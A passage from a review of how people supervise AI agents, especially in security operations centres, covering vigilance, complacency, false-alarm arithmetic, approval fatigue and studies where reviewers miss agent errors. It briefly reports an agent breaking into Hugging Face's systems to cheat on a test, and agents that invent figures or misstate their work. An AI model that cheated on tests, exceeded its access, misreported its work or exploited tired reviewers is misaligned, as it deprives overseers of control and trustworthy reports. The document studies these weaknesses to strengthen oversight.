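Any of these five lapses could help the thief who has the payroll clerk's password. At the end of a quiet night, the analyst may overlook a new line in the list of the agent's steps (declining vigilance). The analyst may also be busy with another incident and not have the list open (complacency). If the agent reports that the clerk is travelling, the analyst may close the case without phoning the clerk (automation bias). The analyst may dismiss the original login alert because the last fifty came from staff in hotels (alert fatigue). Or a planted log entry may mislead the agent into asking to add the thief's server to a list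 of trusted addresses, and the analyst may agree because the last fifty requests were for log searches (approval fatigue).

Alert fatigue leads people to ignore a machine, while automation bias leads them to believe it. One analyst can do both in a single shift, by ignoring the detection software and trusting the agent that sorts its alerts. Approval fatigue, like automation bias, lets harmful actions go ahead, but it can happen without any trust in the agent's judgement, once the analyst has learned that requests are nearly always harmless.

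These causes overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that researchers had typically studied complacency and automation bias separately, and proposed a single model based on attention to explain both. Separating the causes is still useful in practice because they can need different remedies. A rest may help an analyst who has watched a screen for two hours, but it will not reduce the proportion of false alerts.

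### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews and similar teams, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

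Mackworth built a test that was as dull as the operators' work. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

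Participants began to miss more skips after the first half-hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the decline at about 10 per cent, though Shalev calls it drastic, and reports a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments with other tasks, most of the loss came early, at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. A loss of this size matters to a crew hunting submarines, but it could not by itself make a careful analyst start approving almost everything.

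The half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert through a two-hour watch. Some participants also had to listen for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the call came. Others had a second display, on which an aircraft appeared to enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to expect more signals at that point, but the warning made no difference.

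The interruption may have helped the first group more than the encouragement did. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of research, concludes from Mackworth's work that a break, a phone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. So a SOC would probably gain more by rotating analysts every half-hour than by reminding them to concentrate.

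Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell a signal from everything else, from their criterion, or how sure they must be before they report one. People who lose sensitivity confuse skips with ordinary steps more often, while people whose criterion becomes stricter report fewer skips, both real and imaginary. In 1963 one research team attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and another attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. This also reduces both correct and mistaken reports, so it is hard to distinguish from a change in sensitivity or criterion.

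Recent evidence suggests that vigilance declines because people adopt a stricter criterion for responding and their attention lapses, according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. One study they review also linked the decline to lost sensitivity, but later studies using the same method did not.

A stricter criterion may be partly reasonable, because people learn from experience how rare the signals are. An analyst who has seen no real intrusion for a month has reason to expect none tonight. Practice on frequent signals can counteract this. In several studies that *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who trained with rare ones, even after signals had become rare for both groups.

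A skipped step in the clock test is obvious to anyone who is looking, whereas a SOC analyst may need several searches to recognise an intrusion. Analysts also have far more to do. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, performance barely declined over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. Analysts on a busy shift may therefore perform poorly from the start and show little further decline.

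### Relying on a machine that usually works

Mackworth's participants had no machine to help them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people an automated monitor that sometimes failed, and produced the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. The technical report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment.

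Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulator with three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The program corrected most of them, but when it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told all participants that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

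For one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half the group and 9 for the other half. For a second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Each person completed twelve blocks, and the researchers switched the program off without warning for the last two to imitate a total failure.

In the first block, the two groups caught the program's misses about equally well. From the second block on, the group whose program varied in reliability did significantly better, and after the fourth it was catching more than 80 per cent of the misses. The detection rate of the group whose program had constant reliability stayed low. It rose after the program failed completely, but never reached the other group's rate.

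Surprisingly, within the constant group, people whose program missed seven faults in each block were not significantly more alert than people whose program missed two. The researchers had predicted the main result from the psychological idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form an opinion of a device when they first use it and stop revising that opinion if the device keeps behaving the same way. When a program's performance varies, they have a reason to keep checking it.

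People in the constant group were evidently able to see the faults. When the gauges were the only task in an experiment, participants detected the program's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The other tasks had drawn their attention away. A SOC analyst who has to supervise a defence agent while also investigating incidents, writing reports and answering the phone may miss the agent's faults for the same reason. If the agent's work needs watching, the experiments suggest giving someone that job alone, and Mackworth's results suggest doing so only for short periods.

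A defence agent in service would hopefully fail far less often than twice in ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could also limit performance with automation between 99 and 100 per cent reliable, but they did not test this. An analyst whose agent errs once a week gets much less practice at catching errors than the participants in the experiment did, so there is some reason to expect worse results. On the other hand, an analyst may be more careful knowing that a missed error could close a hospital ward, whereas the participants were only monitoring gauges on a screen.

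### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a fully attentive analyst needs alerts worth reading. Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, 20 of them from attacks. A detector catches 90 per cent of the attack events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

| | Attack events | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts per day | 18 | about 1,000 | about 1,018 |

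Only 18 of about 1,018 alerts are real, or 1.8 per cent. In general, if a share b of events are attacks, and the detector flags a share d of attack events and a share f of harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is 0.00002, so harmless events far outnumber attacks, and most of the detector's alerts are false even though it is wrong about only one harmless event in 1,000. People who hear that error rate tend to assume that most of the alerts are real. Forgetting how rare the attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy.

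Reviewing a day's 1,018 alerts at five minutes each would take about 85 hours. More than ten analysts would have to work full eight-hour shifts without a break, and they would find 18 attack events.

Catching every attack event would hardly help, because only 20 of 1,020 alerts would be real, still about 2 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of harmless events instead of 0.1 per cent, it would raise about 118 alerts a day, 15 per cent of them real, and reviewing them would take about ten hours. For half of the alerts to be real, it could flag no more than about one harmless event in 55,000.

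Axelsson made this argument with the same proportions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that left ten records each. When about 2 per cent of alarms are real, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people lose faith in a device when only half its alarms are false. Axelsson relied on this research because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

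Alert fatigue is difficult to train away because, by this calculation, an analyst who closes every alert unread is right more than 98 per cent of the time. Experience reinforces the habit, and the rare mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

Real SOCs can receive many more alerts than in this example. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024), analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC recorded over four years. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01 per cent of all alerts were associated with successful attacks. At five minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take 2,000 hours, so no team could read them one by one. Software has to group, rank or discard most of them before an analyst sees anything.

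Most of the other 99.99 per cent of alerts were not detector errors. Yang and colleagues classed 27 per cent of the alerts as attack attempts that compromised nothing. Another 49 per cent were what they call benign triggers, in which the detector correctly recognised an event that had a legitimate business reason. An administrator who scans the company's own machines for flaws could set off such an alert. A more accurate detector would still raise it, because the scan did happen. Only a person or program with access to the maintenance schedule could tell that the scan was harmless.

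The SOC recorded 11 successful attacks in those four years, so the 0.01 per cent works out at very roughly 1,000 alerts per attack. An analyst who dismisses one of those alerts may get further chances to catch the attack. Over a longer record of 227 successful attacks, staff detected most within a day, although the investigation that followed took 53 days on average. These records include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, so they probably make detection look better than it was.

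In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied what SOC analysts think of their alarms. They argue that alarms that are easier to interpret would reduce "alarm burnout" and lead to better decisions. A company might instead let an agent sort the alerts, which could save thousands of hours. But the analyst then has to supervise the agent, and an agent that sorts alerts consistently and fairly well creates the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency.

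### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Unlike an alert, a permission request stops the work until someone answers, so a person who wants the task finished has a small incentive to approve it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93 per cent of requests, according to the company's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

That figure alone cannot show how carefully they read, since most requests are harmless. To measure how often people catch harmful requests, researchers need requests they know are harmful. Anthropic ran an experiment with such requests before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code.

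Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes how the company tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

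The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its automated check, a language model that judges each action before the agent carries it out. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The published figures are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
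|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, well below their overall rate. Adding the testers to the check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a person to catch them. However, these testers were answering a stream of mostly routine requests, and might have done better if they had seen only a few doubtful ones.

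Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate did not change. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only the smaller part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the beginning. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person.

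With more than 1,000 testers, the 95 per cent margin of error is about two percentage points either way, too small for chance to plausibly explain the low catch rate. The artificial setting is a much larger source of uncertainty. Real users may catch more dangerous commands, because a programmer working on a company's live database has more reason to read a command than a tester with no files to lose. But they could also catch fewer, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. An agent's real mistakes are often less obvious, such as deleting an old file that another team still needs.

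Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that the automated check would replace manual approval by default, and told customers that the change lets agents work longer without interruption. The announcement omits the wording of the commands and how the testers were paid. If they earned more by finishing quickly, they had a direct incentive to approve everything.

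Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the automated check stopped harmless commands in the experiment. This matters because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The wrongful block rate of 0.4 per cent on ordinary traffic in the company's engineering account is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from an earlier test on different commands.

The experiment is good evidence that an approval step can fail badly under conditions much like routine coding. It's weaker evidence that the 13.6 per cent figure applies elsewhere. A SOC analyst who answers four requests a night to disconnect a machine is in a very different position from a tester on the fiftieth request of a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

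### Why people reject plans more often than permissions

Claude Code users now reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently able to refuse even though they approve almost every permission request.

Comparing the two rates does not show, however, that people catch more harm when they review plans. A user may reject a plan because they dislike its approach, not because it is dangerous. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

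It does suggest that people engage more with some kinds of question than others. Users usually see a plan before the work starts, when they are still thinking about the task, and they have an opinion on what they want done. A permission request tends to arrive in the middle of other work and may concern a long command that takes several minutes to decipher.

A SOC could use this difference by having its agent propose a whole response to an incident. For the payroll theft, the agent might propose isolating the laptop, cancelling the clerk's password, searching for other logins and restoring the laptop before the wages are due at six. An analyst who reads these steps together can notice that the agent has left too little time for the last one, which would be hard to see across four separate requests. But approving a plan protects the company only if the agent keeps to it. The agent should have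 to ask again before taking a step outside the plan, such as disconnecting the payroll server.

Many users respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of this is sensible, since nobody needs to approve the same harmless test repeatedly, but most of the rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. If a company counts only the answers to its requests, it will miss the users who no longer receive them.

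### When asking more often lets more harm through

If every request uses up some of a person's attention, even an easy one leaves less for the rest. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to explore when this loss outweighs the benefit of an extra request.

The simulation starts with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. The set deliberately includes many hard cases, such as a destructive command in disguise and a command that looks frightening but only deletes files anyone can download again. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

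The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of requests the reviewer has received so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. Each request after that reduces their reliability by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, down to a minimum, r_min, of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. By the 45th request, their chance of stopping one has fallen to 60 per cent, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20 per cent.

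A dangerous action can get through because the guard gives it a low score and never sends it for review, or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions for review reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 80 of the 125 actions (64 per cent) for review and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending all 125 let 57 per cent through, which is about 12 more of the set's 83 dangerous actions.

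The formula shows when an extra request prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose the reviewer has begun to tire and will see ten more dangerous actions before reaching the minimum. One more request now reduces the chance of stopping each of those ten by two percentage points, which adds 0.2 expected misses. If the reviewer is 80 per cent reliable, the request is worth making only if the action has more than a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous. If only one dangerous action is still to come, that threshold drops to 2.5 per cent. Asking about a doubtful action therefore does the most harm when many dangerous requests will follow it.

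Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the conclusion that asking about everything is worse follows from this assumption and the guard's scores. If reliability did not fall as the number of requests rose, asking about every action would always stop the most harm in this model, though it would waste a lot of time.

Anthropic's experiment supports the curve's downward direction but suggests its values are too high. Turan's simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action when fresh and 20 per cent when exhausted, whereas the real testers stopped about 17 per cent at their best. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, although Mackworth's participants did after half an hour's rest. A more realistic curve might start lower and rise after each break. It might also depend on how long each request takes to read, since two requests to shut down servers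 could be more tiring than twenty to search a log.

Another weakness is that the labels reflect one person's judgement of what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human analysts may disagree more or less than this, but a SOC would have to settle such differences before it could calculate anyone's catch rate.

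A SOC could measure its own curve by mixing test requests with the real ones, as Anthropic did, and making sure that approving a test has no effect. It would need about 100 test requests to estimate a catch rate of around 50 per cent to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. If ten analysts each received one a week, that would take ten weeks, or twenty for separate estimates at the beginning and end of a shift. More frequent tests would shorten this, but they might also keep analysts more alert, as frequent signals in training did in the vigilance studies, in which case the measured catch rate would apply only while the tests continued at that pace.

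## Understanding: why supervisors miss errors they look at

A rested analyst can read every line of an agent's request and still approve the wrong action. To catch an error, the analyst has to know what a correct result looks like, and people learn much of that by doing the work the agent now does.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will follow. In the payroll case, an analyst perceives that the agent has isolated the clerk's laptop and that the clerk's password still works. Comprehending means realising that the thief can therefore log in from another computer. Projecting means foreseeing that the agent will then isolate that computer too, even if it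 is the server that pays the wages.

People can have the facts and still misread them. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. One possible explanation, given in slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, is that the crew set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the pilots knew which digits they had entered but not what the autopilot would do with them.

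### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise an automated system are often slow to take over when it fails, because they have lost track of what is going on. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The supervisor first has to detect the failure and then work out what state the system is in.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, helped people make decisions and then failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Participants lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, because people build up a picture of the situation when they work out an answer themselves but not when they receive one.

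In combined results from 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, more automation went with better performance while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). But it also went with worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34) and with lower situation awareness (−0.29). The last two results are barely statistically significant, and some of the experiments found no loss.

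The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. An agent that recommends isolating a laptop is therefore riskier than one that only rates a login as a probable attack, even if an analyst must approve the isolation, because the analyst is judging the agent's choice instead of making one. Most of these experiments used simplified tasks, so they are better evidence for where the risk begins than for how large it would be in a SOC.

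### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation could make the human supervisor's job harder. She was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, where operators had begun to watch computers run processes they used to run by hand.

In this argument, designers regard people as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they must take over when something goes wrong. These hard cases take skill, which operators used to maintain by doing the routine work that the computer now does. When the computer fails, the plant is in an unusual state and needs an operator who is more skilled than average, but the person on duty is likely to be less skilled than the operators of ten years earlier.

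The loss of manual skill, such as the timing needed to bring a process smoothly to a new level, hardly applies to a security analyst, but the loss of mental skill does. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn how a system behaves by trying things and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

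Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once lacks this knowledge and must make decisions with very little information.

If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task". Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they understand what is happening, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

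Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impossible, practise on a simulator. Neither is a complete remedy. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general methods of diagnosis instead of set responses. Bainbridge also noted, as perhaps the final irony, that training may cost the most at plants that almost never need their operators to intervene, because those operators don't get the practice that frequent alarms provide.

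The paper is mainly reasoning supported by scattered studies, and it does not measure how quickly skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. A company could accept the whole argument and still automate, but it would have to count both the failures automation would prevent and those its staff would handle worse, and find that the first outweighed the second.

### Engineers who are called only when the agent is stuck

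Many software companies keep an engineer on call to deal with faults at any hour. Boris Tane proposes giving that job to AI agents, and has founded a company based on the idea. The agents would investigate alerts and fix what they could. They would wake an engineer only for a problem that was new to them, after gathering the evidence.

The proposal would spare engineers many dull nights. It would also reproduce Bainbridge's problem almost exactly, because engineers would see only the faults the agent couldn't fix and would no longer practise on the rest. In an emergency, an engineer who had never restarted the database would still be learning how it normally recovers.

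In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about failures in complex software, expects that an agent will one day keep trying repairs that make things worse, whereas Tane assumes that an agent will recognise when a problem is beyond it. By the time people step in, they will have to understand both the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs, while the agent may still be changing the system.

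People can often guess from a half-finished repair what a colleague was trying to do. Hochstein argues that they cannot rely on such guesses with an agent, because agents pursue goals in ways that people would not, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test. More capable models might behave in even more complicated ways.

This is a forecast, and Hochstein describes no incident of this kind. An engineer who receives at handover a list of every change the agent made, in order, with a way to undo each one, starts much closer to the original problem than one who receives a summary of the agent's diagnosis. The engineer would also need a way to stop the agent before starting work.

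### Clearer records of an agent's work

If supervisors lose track because they did not do the work, a better record of it might restore their understanding. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, steps, summaries and screenshots.

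In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and checked the results. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. In another task, according to the record, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

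People found the records long, repetitive and tiring to read. For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

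The third study compared the original record with a new interface built around the specification. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click through to the relevant step or screenshot. The 12 participants judged four answers with each version, two of them correct and two incorrect. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

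| | Original record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, a difference of two answers out of 48. Both gains came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. The new interface helped people recognise errors about 15 per cent faster, but they did not recognise more of them.

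The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original record, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have used low confidence to choose which decisions to recheck. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure, so this method would no longer work.

These results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for the effect on speed includes zero, and the one for confidence after a missed error only just excludes it. Participants could use a browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the two versions. Several said they would not take that much trouble in everyday work. The studies show that a designer who measures only speed and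 user confidence could mistake a more persuasive interface for a safer one, but they don't establish that clearer records fail to help.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A sensible plan often leads to a wrong answer. Looking up the prices on the aquarium's website, multiplying by four visits and subtracting is the right way to calculate the saving, but the agent guessed a number in one of the steps. A flowchart step that reads "find the child's price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or made it up.

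A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right if the process usually looks reasonable when the answer is wrong too. Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95 per cent of the cases where it is right and 85 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. A person who sees a reasonable process should then be only about 82 per cent sure of the answer. If the person instead runs a check that 95 per cent of right answers pass but only 10 per cent of wrong ones do, an answer that passes is right about 97 per cent of the time. A check is useful if a wrong answer would probably fail it, however much or little of the agent's work it covers.

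The same mistake is easy to make in a SOC. The payroll agent might examine the account's past logins, the running programs and the outgoing traffic in an order any trainer would approve, but look up the logins of a colleague with a similar username. An analyst who reviews only the plan will miss the error, though comparing the username in the search with the one in the alert would reveal it in seconds.

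The new interface's ticks had a related weakness. They were based on the agent's own record, so if that record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. A tick therefore looked like an independent check but added no evidence beyond the record. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

A record of the agent's actions also leaves out things participants wanted to know: which sources it had ignored, what it had looked for without finding, and where it had chosen between several readings of the task. They praised the list of assumptions for this reason. People who saw only requirements and evidence, without the process, felt lost and went back to the full record more often.

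The agent's written reasoning may not give supervisors the understanding they lack, because it does not always match what drove the agent's actions, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report on how well today's oversight would work as models improve and how it could degrade.

### Thirty-six programmers and their silent defects

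The Microsoft participants judged answers to questions about the web. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed people as they checked an agent's code, and recorded where each check went wrong.

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a visible failure in two others, where it failed the supplied tests and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, the code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

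People readily dealt with the visible failures, since they could not hand in work until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. The researchers traced each of the 43 unfixed defects to the point where the check failed.

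| What the participant did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Ran only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Only six of the misses came from people who did no checking of their own. In 28 others, people checked but never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In Endsley's terms, they could not perceive the problem because they had not looked where it would show. The five who had the evidence failed to comprehend it.

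Participants seldom knew that they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 unfixed defects (79 per cent). Thoroughness ratings were somewhat more informative. Participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other tended to report checking more thoroughly on the one they fixed. But the ratings meant little when compared between people, so a manager could not use them to find the careless analysts in a team.

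Programming skill made a large difference. Self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones still only 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that people catch an agent's errors by knowing the subject, and that practice in using agents doesn't replace that knowledge. But the groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

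People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so telling people to spend longer would not necessarily help. People also spent more of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured its analysts' vigilance by keystrokes could therefore penalise the ones who were thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would find a defect.

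After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects before this feedback and 51 per cent afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood the results. Their confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspicion, since one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap.

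A visible failure may also make people more watchful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

The 39 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average. The researchers planted the defects in short exercises, and some participants put in less effort because nothing was at stake. Professional programmers also usually have colleagues review their code. The breakdown of the misses is likely to be more useful than the average because it suggests a remedy. Before approving an agent's work, an analyst could write down the most damaging mistake the agent could have made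 and the evidence that would reveal it.

### What security staff fear and what they do

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations centre staff at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. They asked how serious each of five risks would be, including invented facts and data leaks. Over-reliance on the model's output received the highest rating in almost every interview, because it could lead an analyst to miss a real attack.

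A few of the interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. They and others blamed tiredness, time pressure and growing familiarity, as well as causes more related to understanding. Analysts who know little about a subject tend to trust a suggestion more than senior colleagues do, and models can give a coherent explanation for a wrong conclusion. Some interviewees thought models were most useful to junior staff, which conflicts with others' view that only experts could reliably spot the errors.

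One manager's model kept flagging the company's backups as theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. An analyst who knew the backup schedule could dismiss the alert at once, but someone who did not know it would find the model's reasoning convincing.

Thurner and colleagues separate what interviewees had experienced from what they only expected. Interviewees had experienced the unverified outputs and the backup alerts. They feared that analysts would gradually skip more reviews until the model was making the decisions, and predicted that a new generation of analysts would be unable to work without it. The interviewees, who had volunteered to talk about language models, ranked over-reliance among risks that the researchers had chosen.

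Fieldwork in a working SOC is more reassuring, but it has a large gap. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months in an American university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team built an agent called the Companion, which looked up the evidence for an alert and drafted a report. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. In the last four months, six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 alerts.

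Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 91 per cent of their final reports, but they kept its verdict in only 67 per cent. They often used knowledge the agent lacked. The agent rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of connection, a tunnel that lets outsiders reach a program on a private computer. Such a tunnel might be alarming in a bank, but university students often set them up.

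At first, the agent gave its output as text. Analysts hardly used it because they could not tell a real search result from an invented one without repeating the search. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of the page each result came from. The language model could not produce images, so it could not have made these up. Use of the agent then rose sharply, peaking at 65 per cent of the week's alerts.

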